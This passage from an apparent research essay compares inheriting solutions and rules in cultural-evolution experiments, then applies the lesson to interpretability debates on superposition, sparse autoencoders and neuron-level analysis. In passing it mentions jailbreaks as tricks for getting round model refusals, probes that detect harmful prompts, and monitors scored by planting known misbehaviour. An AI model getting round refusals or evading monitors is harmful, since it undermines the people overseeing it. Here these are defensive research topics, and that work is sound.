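A successful solution can narrow a search, as a theory can, so passing on only what people did and how well it worked may not be safer than passing on theories. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Perez and Derex, 2026) compared the two kinds of inheritance in an experiment with 400 people.

Participants had to assign eight guests to eight rooms and make them as satisfied as possible. Guests had hidden preferences about their rooms, and some had strong preferences about their neighbours. There are 40,320 possible assignments. Each participant submitted ten, seeing the score after each one, and then produced a final assignment and a rule of the form "X and Y must be neighbours" for others to inherit.

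Each chain had three generations and two branches. The first person's room assignment went to one newcomer and their rule to another, and each newcomer passed on the same kind of information to the next person in their branch. An assignment specifies where all eight guests go, while a rule is much less specific. Because the rooms form a closed loop, 11,520 assignments put any given pair of guests side by side.

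People who inherited a solution submitted an average of 7.8 different assignments out of 11. Those who inherited a rule submitted 9.15, almost the same as the 9.13 submitted by people who inherited nothing. By the third generation, the average had fallen to 7.10 in the solution branch and was 8.64 in the rule branch. Solutions narrowed the search much more than rules did, but rules still narrowed it somewhat. People who inherited a rule tried assignments that were slightly more alike than those tried by people who inherited nothing.

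Both kinds of inheritance improved performance. In the second generation, people who inherited a solution averaged 6,081 points in total over the ten trials and those who inherited a rule averaged 5,959, compared with 5,156 in the first generation. The advantage of inheriting a solution over a rule was small (31 to 218 points, using the 89% credible interval that Perez and Derex had chosen in advance). People with a solution used a working assignment from the start, while those with a rule had to search for one.

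On the last trial, people who inherited solutions averaged 547 points and those who inherited rules averaged 527, with no reliable difference. The interval for the difference runs from a 40-point advantage for solutions to a 2-point advantage for rules, so a modest benefit from inheriting a solution is still quite possible. The people who inherited rules had searched more broadly, with no sign that this led to better assignments by the end, and nobody found the best assignment.

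However, the share of people who submitted a correct rule rose over three generations in the rule branch but not in the solution branch. Perez and Derex suggest that solutions may improve mainly because people keep lucky changes, while rules may improve because people come to understand the problem more accurately. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a finished solution leaves out whatever its maker discovered about why certain arrangements work, so the next person has to discover it again.

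These results undercut the simple advice to pass on data instead of theories. Here the more concrete inheritance narrowed the search more, because it gave people a complete answer to copy and modify, while a general rule left most of the answer open. How much of the answer an inheritance specifies may therefore matter more than whether it is a theory or an observation.

The comparison has limits as advice about data. A single solution gives the recipient much less than a full record of trials, which would include failures and allow comparisons. The rule was also unusually harmless for a theory. Participants could choose only which two guests to name, so nobody could write a sweeping claim about the whole problem, as people did about the wheel. Nobody received both a rule and a solution, though a colleague or teacher would often provide both. People given both might start well because of the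 solution and search more broadly because of the rule, or they might copy the solution and ignore the rule.

Perez and Derex expect rules to be more useful when conditions vary. For example, one traditional rule is that a kayak should be about three times as long as its user is tall. This rule helps a builder more than the exact measurements of a kayak made for someone else. Their experiment did not test this, since every participant had the same guests and rooms.

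### Theories that people want to believe

Derex and colleagues chose their misleading theory partly because few people would think of it themselves. Only one of the 40 people in the group without a theory wrote anything like it at the start. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, an inefficient idea that comes to people naturally.

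The 480 participants fed nine plants on a screen. Each blue nutrient used 2 points, each yellow 6 and each red 10. All the nutrients worked equally well on every plant, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. The plants were grey in half of the chains and coloured in the other half, where many people matched the nutrients to the plants' colours, giving red and blue together to a purple plant, for example. Matching all nine plants used about five times as many points as the best solution.

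Scores rose by about 17 points per generation in the grey chains (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 26.9). In the coloured chains the estimated rise was under 3 points, and the interval included zero (−6.8 to 12.2). People in the coloured chains also tried fewer different solutions, 4.61 in six trials compared with 5.43 in the grey chains. They still cared about results, since they chose to learn from the highest-scoring of three predecessors 78% of the time, slightly more often than people in the grey chains did.

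Part of the difficulty was that it was hard to see that matching lowered scores. Matching reduced the expected score by about 80 points, while chance alone could change the score for nine fed plants by up to 360. But scores in the grey chains were just as noisy, and people there still moved towards the cheap nutrients.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a valley, because an attractive wrong idea seems to have held back people who would otherwise have improved. It is weaker evidence about inheritance, because Saral and colleagues varied how tempting the idea was, not whether anyone passed it on. Newcomers also saw both their chosen predecessor's written advice and full solution. The colour matching may have persisted because of the advice, because people copied the solution, or because each newcomer independently found the idea convincing.

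## Lessons for research and for interpretability

Wentworth's post does not mention interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models, so applying the wheel experiments to it is an argument by analogy. New researchers inherit short theories of how neural networks work, as students in Lille inherited a sentence or two about the wheel. These theories influence which experiments the researchers run. An experiment designed within a theory may be unable to reveal what the theory omits, just as students who built only balanced wheels never saw what an unbalanced one did.

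The analogy could fail at any of these steps. Researchers read more than one theory, argue about them in public, and have years instead of five trials. A recent dispute over whether single neurons are worth studying is a useful test of the analogy, partly because someone who helped establish the older view has explained why he gave it up.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a neural network computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Early interpretability researchers tried to explain networks by working out what each neuron responds to, but some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

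The leading explanation was superposition, the view that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. On this view, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. With *n* neurons, at most *n* directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but many more can be close to it.

Three concepts can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The network reads a concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's direction and adding up the results. When only the first concept is present, this gives 1 for the first and −½ for each of the others, and the network can ignore negative readings. When two are present, the reading for each is ½ instead of 1, so the scheme works best if few concepts occur together. The first neuron's activation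 changes for all three concepts, so anyone who studies only that neuron will find it confusing.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the activations *a* into a longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then uses *f* to produce a reconstruction *â* of the original activations. In a basic version, training minimizes

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

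The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes large or numerous entries in *f*, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers call the entries of *f* latents and hope that each one corresponds to a single concept.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. An evaluator who did not know which were which rated the features much more interpretable than the neurons. The article also stated the underlying theory briefly enough to pass on: the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

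### Disappointing tools and readable neurons

By 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had done extensive work on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether these helped with a practical task. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

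Ordinary linear probes scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes restricted to about 20 autoencoder latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts because they would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

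The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. However, a poor result for the tool does not refute superposition, because an autoencoder can miss most of the features even when they exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

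In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged superposition itself in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image model called InceptionV1 appeared to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car feature this way for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

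He blames the apparent disorder on flaws in the older model's architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Much of the remaining apparent mixing comes from neurons whose role expands step by step. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

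Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire measured this more systematically. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model and found that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

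*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, which connects two inputs that otherwise look unrelated. An automated description of when it fires did not mention John.

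In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is strong evidence against constant mixing, but it doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

### Did the theory close off the subject?

On one reading, this repeats the wheel experiment. Researchers inherited the idea that neurons were too tangled to study, built tools that replaced them, and so rarely saw evidence against it. Shone and Dunlap observe that few of today's interpretability tools use neurons. Researchers also pass the idea on in very short form. *NeuronScope* (2026) introduces it in one sentence, saying that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, and cites a 2022 paper.

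But people did look at neurons. In 2022, Anthropic tried to make them easier to interpret by changing the function that computes their activations. This raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, according to a summary on LessWrong, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI examined neurons directly and counted only about 1.7% as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Those researchers had evidence for their pessimism, although the tools of the time may have made the neurons look less interpretable than they were.

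The second reading is that the idea of superposition led to work that later corrected it. Nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Autoencoders gave them a standard to compare neurons against and a task to test them on, which was tracing circuits. Goodfire had also worked with autoencoders and explained them in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*.

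Someone could distinguish between the two readings by studying the neurons of a language model from 2022 or 2023, first with the methods of that period and then with current ones. If the old methods work well, the theory probably kept people from seeing something they could have found at the time. If only the new methods work, researchers lost much less by abandoning neurons. If neither works, the models themselves have changed, and the old theory may have been reasonable for the old models.

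Cammarata has done something like this for images. When he retrains the original InceptionV1, its deep layers are still messy, but the least readable neurons have spread to related concepts. This suggests that both the model and the tools contributed to the problem. It is harder to establish how much researchers' beliefs delayed the discovery, because there is no comparison group of researchers who never heard of superposition.

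It is also too early to treat the new view as correct. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons 23 models need to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Within each family of standard models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number for each token, or piece of text. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so someone tracing its computation would have far more to explain.

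In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more. If she is right, the inherited theory of superposition was partial, like those in the wheel experiments.

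Sam Marks, who has used sparse autoencoders to remove unwanted correlations from classifiers, argues that Google DeepMind's experiment was not a good test of them. He says that even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not make a probe with few inputs generalize better than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team changed its mind because of several failed applications and known defects, not this result alone. Anthropic continues to adapt autoencoders. For instance, it averages activations over a whole turn of conversation, because a short transcript can otherwise produce thousands to millions of feature activations to read.

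### Without a speed to measure

The main difference between the wheel experiment and interpretability is that students saw the wheel's exact speed after each completed run. Even with no theory, or a bad one, they could tell which of two wheels was faster and keep it. Interpretability researchers often have no agreed way to score whether an explanation is correct. As Smith and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, and such a list may not exist.

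A plausible explanation still needs to be tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found activity that appeared to predict social emotions, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Similarly, several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

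Wentworth's advice to drop bad theories and iterate is therefore harder to follow in interpretability, because iteration needs a score. But inherited theories may be a more serious problem there. Some people in the 2025 wheel experiment kept a misleading theory through five accurately measured trials. Feedback on a mistaken theory of neural networks is less decisive, although more people are criticizing the theory.

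Downstream tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, can be defined without mentioning interpretability, and they provide a partial score for its methods. The scores are informative only when compared with simple baselines, which show how much of the success required the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several promising autoencoder results with simpler techniques. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by apparent improvements that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Without the baselines, their scores would have seemed to confirm the theory.

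Even with good baselines, a task score is more like the wheel's speed than the understanding score. For example, a linear probe can identify harmful prompts almost perfectly without explaining how the model represents harm. Failure on a task is also hard to interpret. After their experiment, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the linear probe.

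Neurons have had mixed results on similar tests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They have the practical advantage of needing no extra training or labels, but their detection performance would also be disappointing by the standard the DeepMind team used.

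The choice of data matters too. Tigges and colleagues used short descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but they used random text for comparison. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that interpretability is meant to help with novel and unexpected behaviour, which an ordinary sample of text may not contain.

Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting from fully decomposing models to work with more immediate uses, namely monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Researchers can score a monitor by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor catches it. An investigation into why a model misbehaved is harder to score because its result is an explanation.

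### Handing over a result

None of the experiments studied professional researchers, so any advice for researchers involves some extrapolation. The advice to pass on rules of thumb as well as best results has the most direct support. In the 2026 study of rules and solutions, inheriting either one helped, but nobody received both, so the value of combining them is an inference.

Indirect evidence supports stating what a theory leaves untested. Preschoolers found more of a toy's other functions when the teacher broke off her lesson, perhaps because the interruption made them think there was more to find. No one has tested whether a written warning about the untested parts of a theory has the same effect on adults.

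It also seems wise to vary something that should make no difference if the theory is right. The students in Lille who had built both kinds of wheel had the most even understanding, though that evidence is only suggestive. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an example from interpretability. Under the hypothesis, a direction in the space of activations represents a concept, and moving further in that direction only makes the concept stronger. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He set out to create such a vector, so the result shows that the hypothesis can fail, but not how often.

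The case for reporting observations separately from interpretation rests entirely on inference, because no experiment has compared a note that mixes the two with one that separates them. The 2019 experiment compared data alone with data plus a theory. Bucky's story of the motor illustrates why separation might help. The test engineers' impression that the test was too harsh was an observation, while the calculations depended on inputs that someone had entered by hand. If the handover had listed those inputs separately, someone might have checked them before the team lost months.

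Letting some people start without the theory could help or hurt. In the 2025 experiment, people who inherited no theory arrived at neither the correct theory nor the misleading one, and they probably earned less than those who inherited the correct one. A research group might benefit from having a few members who start afresh, even if those members do worse individually, but no experiment has tested such a mixed group.

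ChristianKl, another commenter on Wentworth's post, wrote that if Wentworth was right, scientists should write up data so that lay people who have not learned the field's theory can work with it. Interpretability already has something like this. Neuronpedia is a public website with more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. In November 2026, it announced in *The Residual Stream* that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Outsiders can study these neurons without relying on the autoencoders' categories, although the explanations displayed beside the neurons can also influence newcomers.

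A small change to a handover note could put several of these suggestions into practice. Suppose a student in Lille had written, "Weights close to the axle are faster." A better version would be:

> The wheel covers the distance faster when all four weights are close to the axle. I only compared balanced wheels, so I can't say whether the weights have to match. Keep three weights in and move the fourth out a few notches. Try this on more than one spoke. Some of these wheels may not roll.

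This fits within the experiment's limit of 340 characters and doesn't require the writer to know about the centre of mass. The test can cost money, because a wheel that fails earns nothing, whereas one at 128 m/h earns €1.70. The best wheel would earn about €2.92, so finding it early could make up for one failure within two trials. But the writer's bonus depended on the next student's first two wheels, which gave writers a reason to recommend something safe. Researchers whose reputations depend on others quickly reproducing their results may face a similar incentive.

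An interpretability researcher might likewise write, "This neuron detects legal language." With invented numbers, a more useful note would be:

> Of this neuron's 200 strongest activations in a sample of web text, 180 were in contracts or court rulings. Switching it off made words such as "pursuant" less likely there. I think it detects legal language, but I haven't checked its weak or negative activations. The next step is to test formal text that isn't legal and to check whether a list of twenty legal words predicts the activations just as well.

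Formal text that isn't legal corresponds to the unbalanced wheel. If the neuron fires just as strongly on a wedding invitation, it may be detecting formality. If the word list, a simple baseline, predicts the activations equally well, the neuron may be responding to particular words rather than to legal language in general.

Recipients may not retain all of a note, just as many people kept only one part of the correct theory of the wheel. It may therefore be safer to put the proposed test first and the interpretation last.
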